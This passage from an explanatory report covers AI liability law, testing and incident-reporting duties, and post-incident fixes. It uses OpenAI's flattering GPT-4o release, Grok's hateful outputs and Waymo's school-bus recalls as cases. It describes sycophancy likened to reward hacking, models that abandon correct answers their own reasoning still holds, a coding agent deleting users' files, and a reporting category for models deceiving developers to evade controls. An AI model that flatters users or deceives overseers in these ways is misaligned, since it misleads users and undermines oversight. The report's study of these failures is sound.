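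The airline's choice also depends on the legal standard. The table assumes strict liability, under which the airline pays for every error, however careful it was. Under negligence, the standard in Moffatt's case, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would regard the full check as reasonable care, the airline would choose it once about 28% of misled customers claimed, compared with 35% under strict liability. But the airline would have to know in advance what the court would accept.

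Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general case decades before chatbots became common. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

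*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm, however, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the probability that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the firm's assets, which limit what it can pay. A firm that expects a lawsuit after one accident in five therefore takes only as much care as it would if lawsuits were certain and the harm were a fifth as large.

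### When rules set in advance work better

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between making firms pay afterwards and regulating their behaviour beforehand: whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they will face a lawsuit, who knows more about the risk, and the administrative costs of each system.

Inability to pay matters most for very large harms. Take a start-up with $10 million in assets and an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. A test that costs $500,000 and halves that chance would prevent $5 million of expected damage. But the company can pay at most $10 million, so the test would reduce its expected payments by only $50,000, and the company has no financial reason to run it. Shavell pointed out that even a large firm can do more harm than it can pay for.

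Firms often escape lawsuits when harm is hard to trace or falls on many people a little at a time, as can happen with health and environmental risks. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice could also be hard to trace, since the user may have become ill anyway and may have ignored better advice from others. A safety rule avoids both problems because the firm has to obey it whether or not anyone sues.

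Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, because a firm tends to know more about its own risks than a regulator does. In the model, a regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation can have the advantage if the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. Firms that underestimate a risk take even less care than the weak threat of a lawsuit would otherwise lead them to take, and a rule can correct this.

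These considerations conflict in the Air Canada case. The airline could easily pay for its chatbot's errors and knew its refund policy far better than any regulator could, which favors liability after the fact. But few of the customers it misled were likely to claim, which favors rules in advance. For an AI system that could cause a disaster, the responsible company's inability to pay for the damage is a strong reason to have rules in advance, provided the regulator knows enough to write sensible ones.

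Shavell concluded that it is usually best to combine regulation and liability. In the chatbot example, suppose that one in five misled customers makes a claim. With only the threat of lawsuits, a shop whose chatbot's errors cost customers $50 each would check nothing, even though the cheap check would prevent $25,000 of losses for $10,000. A company whose errors cost $2,000 each would pay for the full check. A regulator could therefore require just the cheap check from everyone, and the threat of lawsuits would lead the riskier company to do the full one. With rules alone, the regulator might require the full check from the shop as well, where it would cost far more than it saved.

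Even under the combination, the airline with the $650 errors would stop at the cheap check when the full one would be better for society. When lawsuits are very unlikely or a firm's assets are very small, liability adds nothing to the rule. The model also assumes that every firm obeys the regulator.

### Later cases about AI answers

Courts have since begun to deal with generative AI. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. According to Techdirt, the summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps by confusing them with other companies. The publishers had first sent Google a cease-and-desist letter but got no adequate response. The court held Google directly responsible because the summaries were its own content rather than just a list of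 links.

Google, like Air Canada, had argued that people could check for themselves. The security researcher Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected this argument, along with the argument that users generally know not to trust AI blindly. If other courts agree, the warnings that Arnold described will give companies less protection than he expected. The ruling may not last, since Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, an RT report in Texas Guardian.

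Air Canada had to pay damages but didn't have to change anything, whereas the injunction requires Google to stop spreading particular false claims. But the injunction protects only those two publishers. Another business misidentified as a fraudster in Google's summaries would have to discover the error and go to court itself.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to have a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed. The decision only requires Google to defend itself. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit with higher stakes, in which a Florida pastor alleges, but has yet to prove, that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary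 embolism.

Some US senators from both parties want to go further and make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, including cyberattacks by rogue AI agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm, which is roughly what Shavell's model would predict.

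### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to hold developers liable for some harms. Its new Product Liability Directive took effect at EU level on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive still covers products placed on the market before the 2026 deadline, according to The Art of Service's *EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853)*. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, courts may have to decide when a new version counts as a new product.

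An EU directive extends no-fault liability to software (Council of the EU, 2024). According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires.

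The makers of defective components are also liable. This partly answers Bridges's question, because a person injured by a product containing a faulty AI model may be able to claim compensation from the model's developer without a contract between them.

Updates matter because software can become dangerous after its release. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, but it loses that defence if the defect came from an update, or the lack of one, within its control. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces a passage of EU law under which a manufacturer can be liable if its failure to supply security updates causes damage. So a developer that learns of a dangerous fault has a legal reason to fix it for all its users, not only to compensate the first person to complain.

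The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This gives anticipatory research some legal weight, because a developer will have more trouble arguing that a fault was undiscoverable once researchers have published a way to find it. The defence could also discourage a company from publishing such research on its own products, though research published by others would still count against it.

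The directive would not help Moffatt, because he lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used it for professional purposes. Someone who lost family photographs to a coding agent might therefore have a claim, but a business that lost its customer database would not.

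The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several incidents with AI agents have revived the debate over liability, including who is responsible for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

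### Duties to test and to report

Other laws require developers to act before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to reduce the large-scale risks they find. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

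Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code has each provider decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This might have helped Microsoft when users in India complained about Sydney and no one responsible for Bing noticed.

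California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. Developers largely choose their own tests, but they can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they break their published commitments.

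Both laws also require developers to report incidents. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a product, its provider generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

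| Law | Before harm | After harm or a dangerous event |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Take reasonable care, usually with no outside check | Compensate people who prove carelessness and loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No required tests | Compensate injured people regardless of fault |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Evaluate the model and reduce major risks | Report serious incidents |
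| California SB 53 | Publish a risk framework and a report on each new model | Report critical safety incidents |

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required companies selling digital products there to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also file a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. These duties could apply if an attacker exploited a flaw in an AI product, but would not apply if the product gave a customer a wrong answer about a refund.

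Reporting duties can help prevent failures even though they usually begin after something has gone wrong. In Shavell's terms, reports give the regulator knowledge that individual firms lack. A developer sees mainly its own failures, while an authority that receives reports from several developers can notice a pattern and warn others or change its rules.

The benefit depends on what developers have to report. Most of SB 53's reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Codex's deletion of users' files in July would probably not have qualified, although other developers would have wanted to know about a pattern of such deletions across several companies' agents.

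## How a flattering version of ChatGPT passed its release checks

Unlike Air Canada, which never explained how it had tested its chatbot, OpenAI described in some detail how an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT passed its checks in April 2025. The company had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised them too much. When one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had promise. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

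Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. They had been measuring it since 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses and then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

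The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

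An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × primary signal + *w* × approval.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
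| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It added that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) likewise report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

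### What each check showed

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The eventual winner was called HH inside the company.

**Offline evaluations** run a model on prepared questions, without live users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. HH's results generally looked good.

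**Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. A model would therefore not have failed these evaluations for flattering an ordinary user.

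In expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model, HH, at length. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more damaging account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result, but in that case OpenAI's account understates what its staff had noticed.

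In an A/B test, OpenAI gave candidate versions to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and habits with those of other users. People preferred the responses of the candidate HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded, so it was less independent than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether the model was better. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does well in both the training and the test. This is close to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

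Automated evaluations and A/B tests favoured the update, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode to be putting those results above the judgement of people who had used the model.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
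|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 April | Monitored early use and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided to withdraw the update and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The new system prompt told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", according to Goldman (2025) in Fortune. OpenAI could make this change within hours, and it reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid noticeable flattery.

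The rollback restored GG, the late-March version, which had the same fault. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

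The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was public for less than a week, so it can't account for most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. The cases also don't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway. But they are a reason to treat sycophancy as more than an irritating habit, and to ask whether returning to GG was enough.

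On 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality, as launch-blocking, even on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and even when an A/B test looks good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check models more closely against its behaviour guidelines;
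- sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### What researchers already knew

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had a simulated user state a view and then ask the model for its opinion on questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research that had no agreed answer. A sycophantic model picks the user's answer more often than chance. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

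In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind repeated the tests on the company's PaLM models and added sums that were plainly wrong, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all the models rejected the sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. A short round of extra training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth mostly stopped this in the bigger models. The training took about six hours on 512 chips for the largest model. It helped less on the opinion questions, where it cut agreement with the user by at most 10%.

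OpenAI could have taken some comfort from a footnote in that paper, which mentions that ChatGPT showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. But two months later Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, reported sycophancy in five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used four tests:

- Feedback: does the assistant praise a poem, argument or solution more when the user claims to have written it or to like it?
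- Challenge: does it abandon a correct answer when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Suggestion: does its accuracy fall when the user tentatively proposes a wrong answer? The largest drop was 27%, in Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4 held up best.
- Mimicry: if the user credits a poem to the wrong poet, does it repeat the error even though it can name the right one?

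They also looked for a cause in the human ratings used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a model to predict which response people had preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much people care about that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of preference, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6%, but reinforcement learning can exploit a small advantage repeatedly.

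This research gave OpenAI good reason to suspect that a reward built on thumbs-ups might do harm, but did not prove that it would. As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly for predicted human approval, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. OpenAI had to measure the effect in its own model to know whether sycophancy would increase or decrease.

### Why this knowledge did not reach the decision

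OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the company had not made any of this work part of its release process, so managers comparing the candidates had figures for coding ability and user satisfaction but none for flattery. The testers who disliked HH had only their impressions to offer as evidence.

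The figures OpenAI did have also mattered commercially, because by April 2025 the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and so didn't plan to announce it, which suggests that nobody was looking for a dangerous change in behaviour.

In OpenAI's defence, testers may often dislike a new tone that users later welcome, and a company that let any tester's unease stop a release would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have delayed the release by a few days to test the model for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already published their tests and code, and Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

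Steven Adler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, argues that OpenAI should definitely have had such tests, but also asks what they would have shown. The published tests might have missed part of the fault. The feedback test compares an assistant's praise for work the user likes with its praise for work the user dislikes, so a model that praises everything lavishly could score well. The challenge test doesn't cover an assistant that endorses a bad business plan before anyone has objected. OpenAI would have needed to compare HH's praise with the earlier version's on the same prompts, and its testers' complaints could have led it to do so.

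A poor score would not necessarily have stopped the release either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026 despite a lower score on its own test for destructive actions. Someone has to decide in advance what score is too low and have the authority to hold the model back.

### Sycophancy measurements since the rollback

OpenAI first published launch results for sycophancy with GPT-5, its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, because a system prompt has less influence than training. On prepared conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

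This is good evidence of a real improvement, since sycophancy declined in live conversations as well as prepared ones. But the card doesn't give the absolute rate in live use. Adler's worry also still applies, because a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations with users in distress by 65–80%.

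Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked the company's chatbot for advice about their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story.

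Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice scenarios for its next models. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in, a method similar to the simulated releases that OpenAI now runs. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data alone.

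Rates are much higher when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who made a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
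|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. The false-belief columns also include some cases (2% to 8%, depending on the model) in which the first reply already lacked the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Still, collapses increase enough with conversation length to matter for testing. A developer that stopped at five turns would have found none for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes.

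Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model abandoned a correct position. When they could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of cases. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a correction, but the reply left the correction out. More knowledge would not have helped in such cases.

A developer also can't assume that one test covers every form of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt even before fine-tuning. At that stage the models mostly did not give in when a user objected, but every version with further training did. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved more of this later training, so each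 could have changed how readily the model gave in.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI did add sycophancy tests, at least for GPT-5. Because the scores improved, that release could not show whether a bad score would have blocked it. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, which is a clearer sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch.

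OpenAI's August 2026 update of ChatGPT's default models is evidence to the contrary. The safety card for that update has no section on sycophancy, though it covers emotional reliance, a related problem. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant decline in performance but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses during online experiments.

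OpenAI had better grounds for that decision than for the one in April 2025. The online experiments measured bad responses directly instead of user satisfaction, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the version from May 2026, at 14.8%. But OpenAI again let a favourable trial with users outweigh a warning from another test, and it planned to investigate why the results differed only after the launch.

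## What a fix changes and whether it holds

OpenAI's prompt edit and rollback made ChatGPT less flattering within days, but neither changed the training that had taught the model to flatter people.

Most post-incident fixes fall into six kinds. The table lists them from the shallowest, limits on a product's use, to the deepest, changes in the training that caused the fault.

| Fix | Speed | Side effects | How it fails |
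|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Hours or days | Blocks harmless uses as well | The fault appears within the limit, or returns when the developer lifts it |
| System prompt edit | Hours | Can change replies on unrelated subjects | The model follows it loosely or too literally, or a later edit undoes it |
| Output filter | Quick for a word list, slower for a trained classifier | Blocks some good answers | Harmful text gets through in a form the filter doesn't recognise |
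| Rollback | About a day | Loses the newer version's improvements | The older version has the same fault |
| Further training on failing cases | Hours of computing, plus time to prepare data and test | Can weaken other abilities | The model improves only on similar cases |
| Change to the training that caused the fault | Often not until the next model | Expensive, and can alter much else | The developer has misjudged the cause |

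OpenAI could have used either kind of retraining on GPT-4o. It could have collected conversations in which the model flattered someone, written better replies and trained the model on those, or it could have trained the model again with less weight on thumbs-up ratings. The first approach requires only examples of the flattery, whereas the second helps only if the ratings caused it.

A usage limit requires neither, which is why developers often try it first, as Microsoft did with Bing's turn limits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also imposed limits after one of its cars, with nobody aboard, drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car had detected the water but only slowed down. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving where and when fast roads were likely to flood. These limits would make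 the cars meet floodwater less often but would not improve how they handled it. The company's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and dates from 6 May, when Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy.

Output filters also leave the model unchanged. In a draft of its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check users' questions and the answers of its Grok chatbot for material on weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The model can still write a dangerous answer, so someone who finds a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise will receive it.

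### Grok's failures in May and July 2025

Grok publicly answers questions from users on the social network X. It had at least three embarrassing episodes in the first seven months of 2025. In February, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated its answers so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, xAI's owner, when asked who spreads misinformation. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Hitler.

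xAI explained the May episode in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone had changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

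Less than eight weeks later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. The instructions responsible included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others telling it to reflect the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging. Grok therefore produced more hate speech in threads that already contained it.

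xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The update had been live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay.

The promises made in May mostly addressed how the May fault got in. A rule against unreviewed prompt edits doesn't stop a code change from bringing back old instructions, and outsiders can catch a bad instruction in a published prompt only if that prompt is the one in use. The round-the-clock team was the broader measure because it could respond to a fault whatever the cause. It may have shortened the July episode, but Grok was still online hours after staff had noticed the problem.

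A regression test might have worked better. After every change, no matter who made it or how, xAI could have automatically tested the live chatbot on a fixed set of ordinary questions and hostile threads. xAI would haveQuickly seen Grok bringing up South Africa in reply to a question about software, and would probably have seen it praising Hitler. In July 2025, a group of US lawmakers asked xAI what it tested before updating Grok and whether any of the tests covered antisemitism (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

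The July fault also came back through web search, independently of xAI's instructions. Willison (2025) reprints a statement of 15 July about Grok 4, the company's new model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier incident. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model searched Musk's posts to answer a question about Israel and Palestine. xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt again.

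### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's record is easier to follow than xAI's because US carmakers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In this case, a recall means that Waymo files a report and updates its software, and the cars stay on the road.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems of this kind. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated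 that it was obstructing the bus, and moved. As with GPT-4o, a change that was presumably an improvement in itself had combined badly with something else.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction for that specific cause on all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that they would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The rollout was complete eight weeks after the first case, which is fairly quick for a change to driving software.

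The violations continued. On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) adds that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its updates. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient.

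Some of those five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took until 17 November. But that can't explain why violations continued into January. By the middle of that month, Austin had counted 24 violations, the latest only two days before the district's statement, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

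NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a detailed preliminary account of that case, which happened on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the same bus.

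The car stopped for the school bus and stayed there until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The November update had changed how the car weighed stopping against obstructing the bus. In its filing, Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but nothing about remote assistants. That morning, the car could easily have passed a regression test built around the original fault.

NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's update was adequate. It opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query is not a finding, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo replied that it had received no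 school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The fix could have made incidents much rarer even though most of them came after its rollout ended. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks by then, and the period afterwards was longer. In Austin, violations rose from 19 to 24 over about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week compared with 1.5 before. The numbers are small and the period included the winter holidays, but the lower rate is consistent with a fix that removed one cause and left others.

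Waymo has had similar trouble with construction zones. In another 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software fix.

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it cited its wider safety record, claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

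If that figure is right, it is a good reason not to take the cars off the road altogether, since people would presumably make many of the same trips in more dangerous vehicles. But it is nearly useless for judging whether the school bus fix worked. Waymo reported no collisions from that fault, so the crash rate would be the same whether or not the update worked. To see whether the fix has held, Waymo has to count how often the fault occurs, preferably per encounter with a stopped bus, because its fleet keeps growing.

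### Training on examples and training on reasons

Developers of language models usually can't name the feature that caused a behaviour, as Waymo's engineers could when they identified what made a car move. So when developers want to fix the model itself, they train it further and then test whether its behaviour has changed. It may have changed only in the cases they thought to train on.

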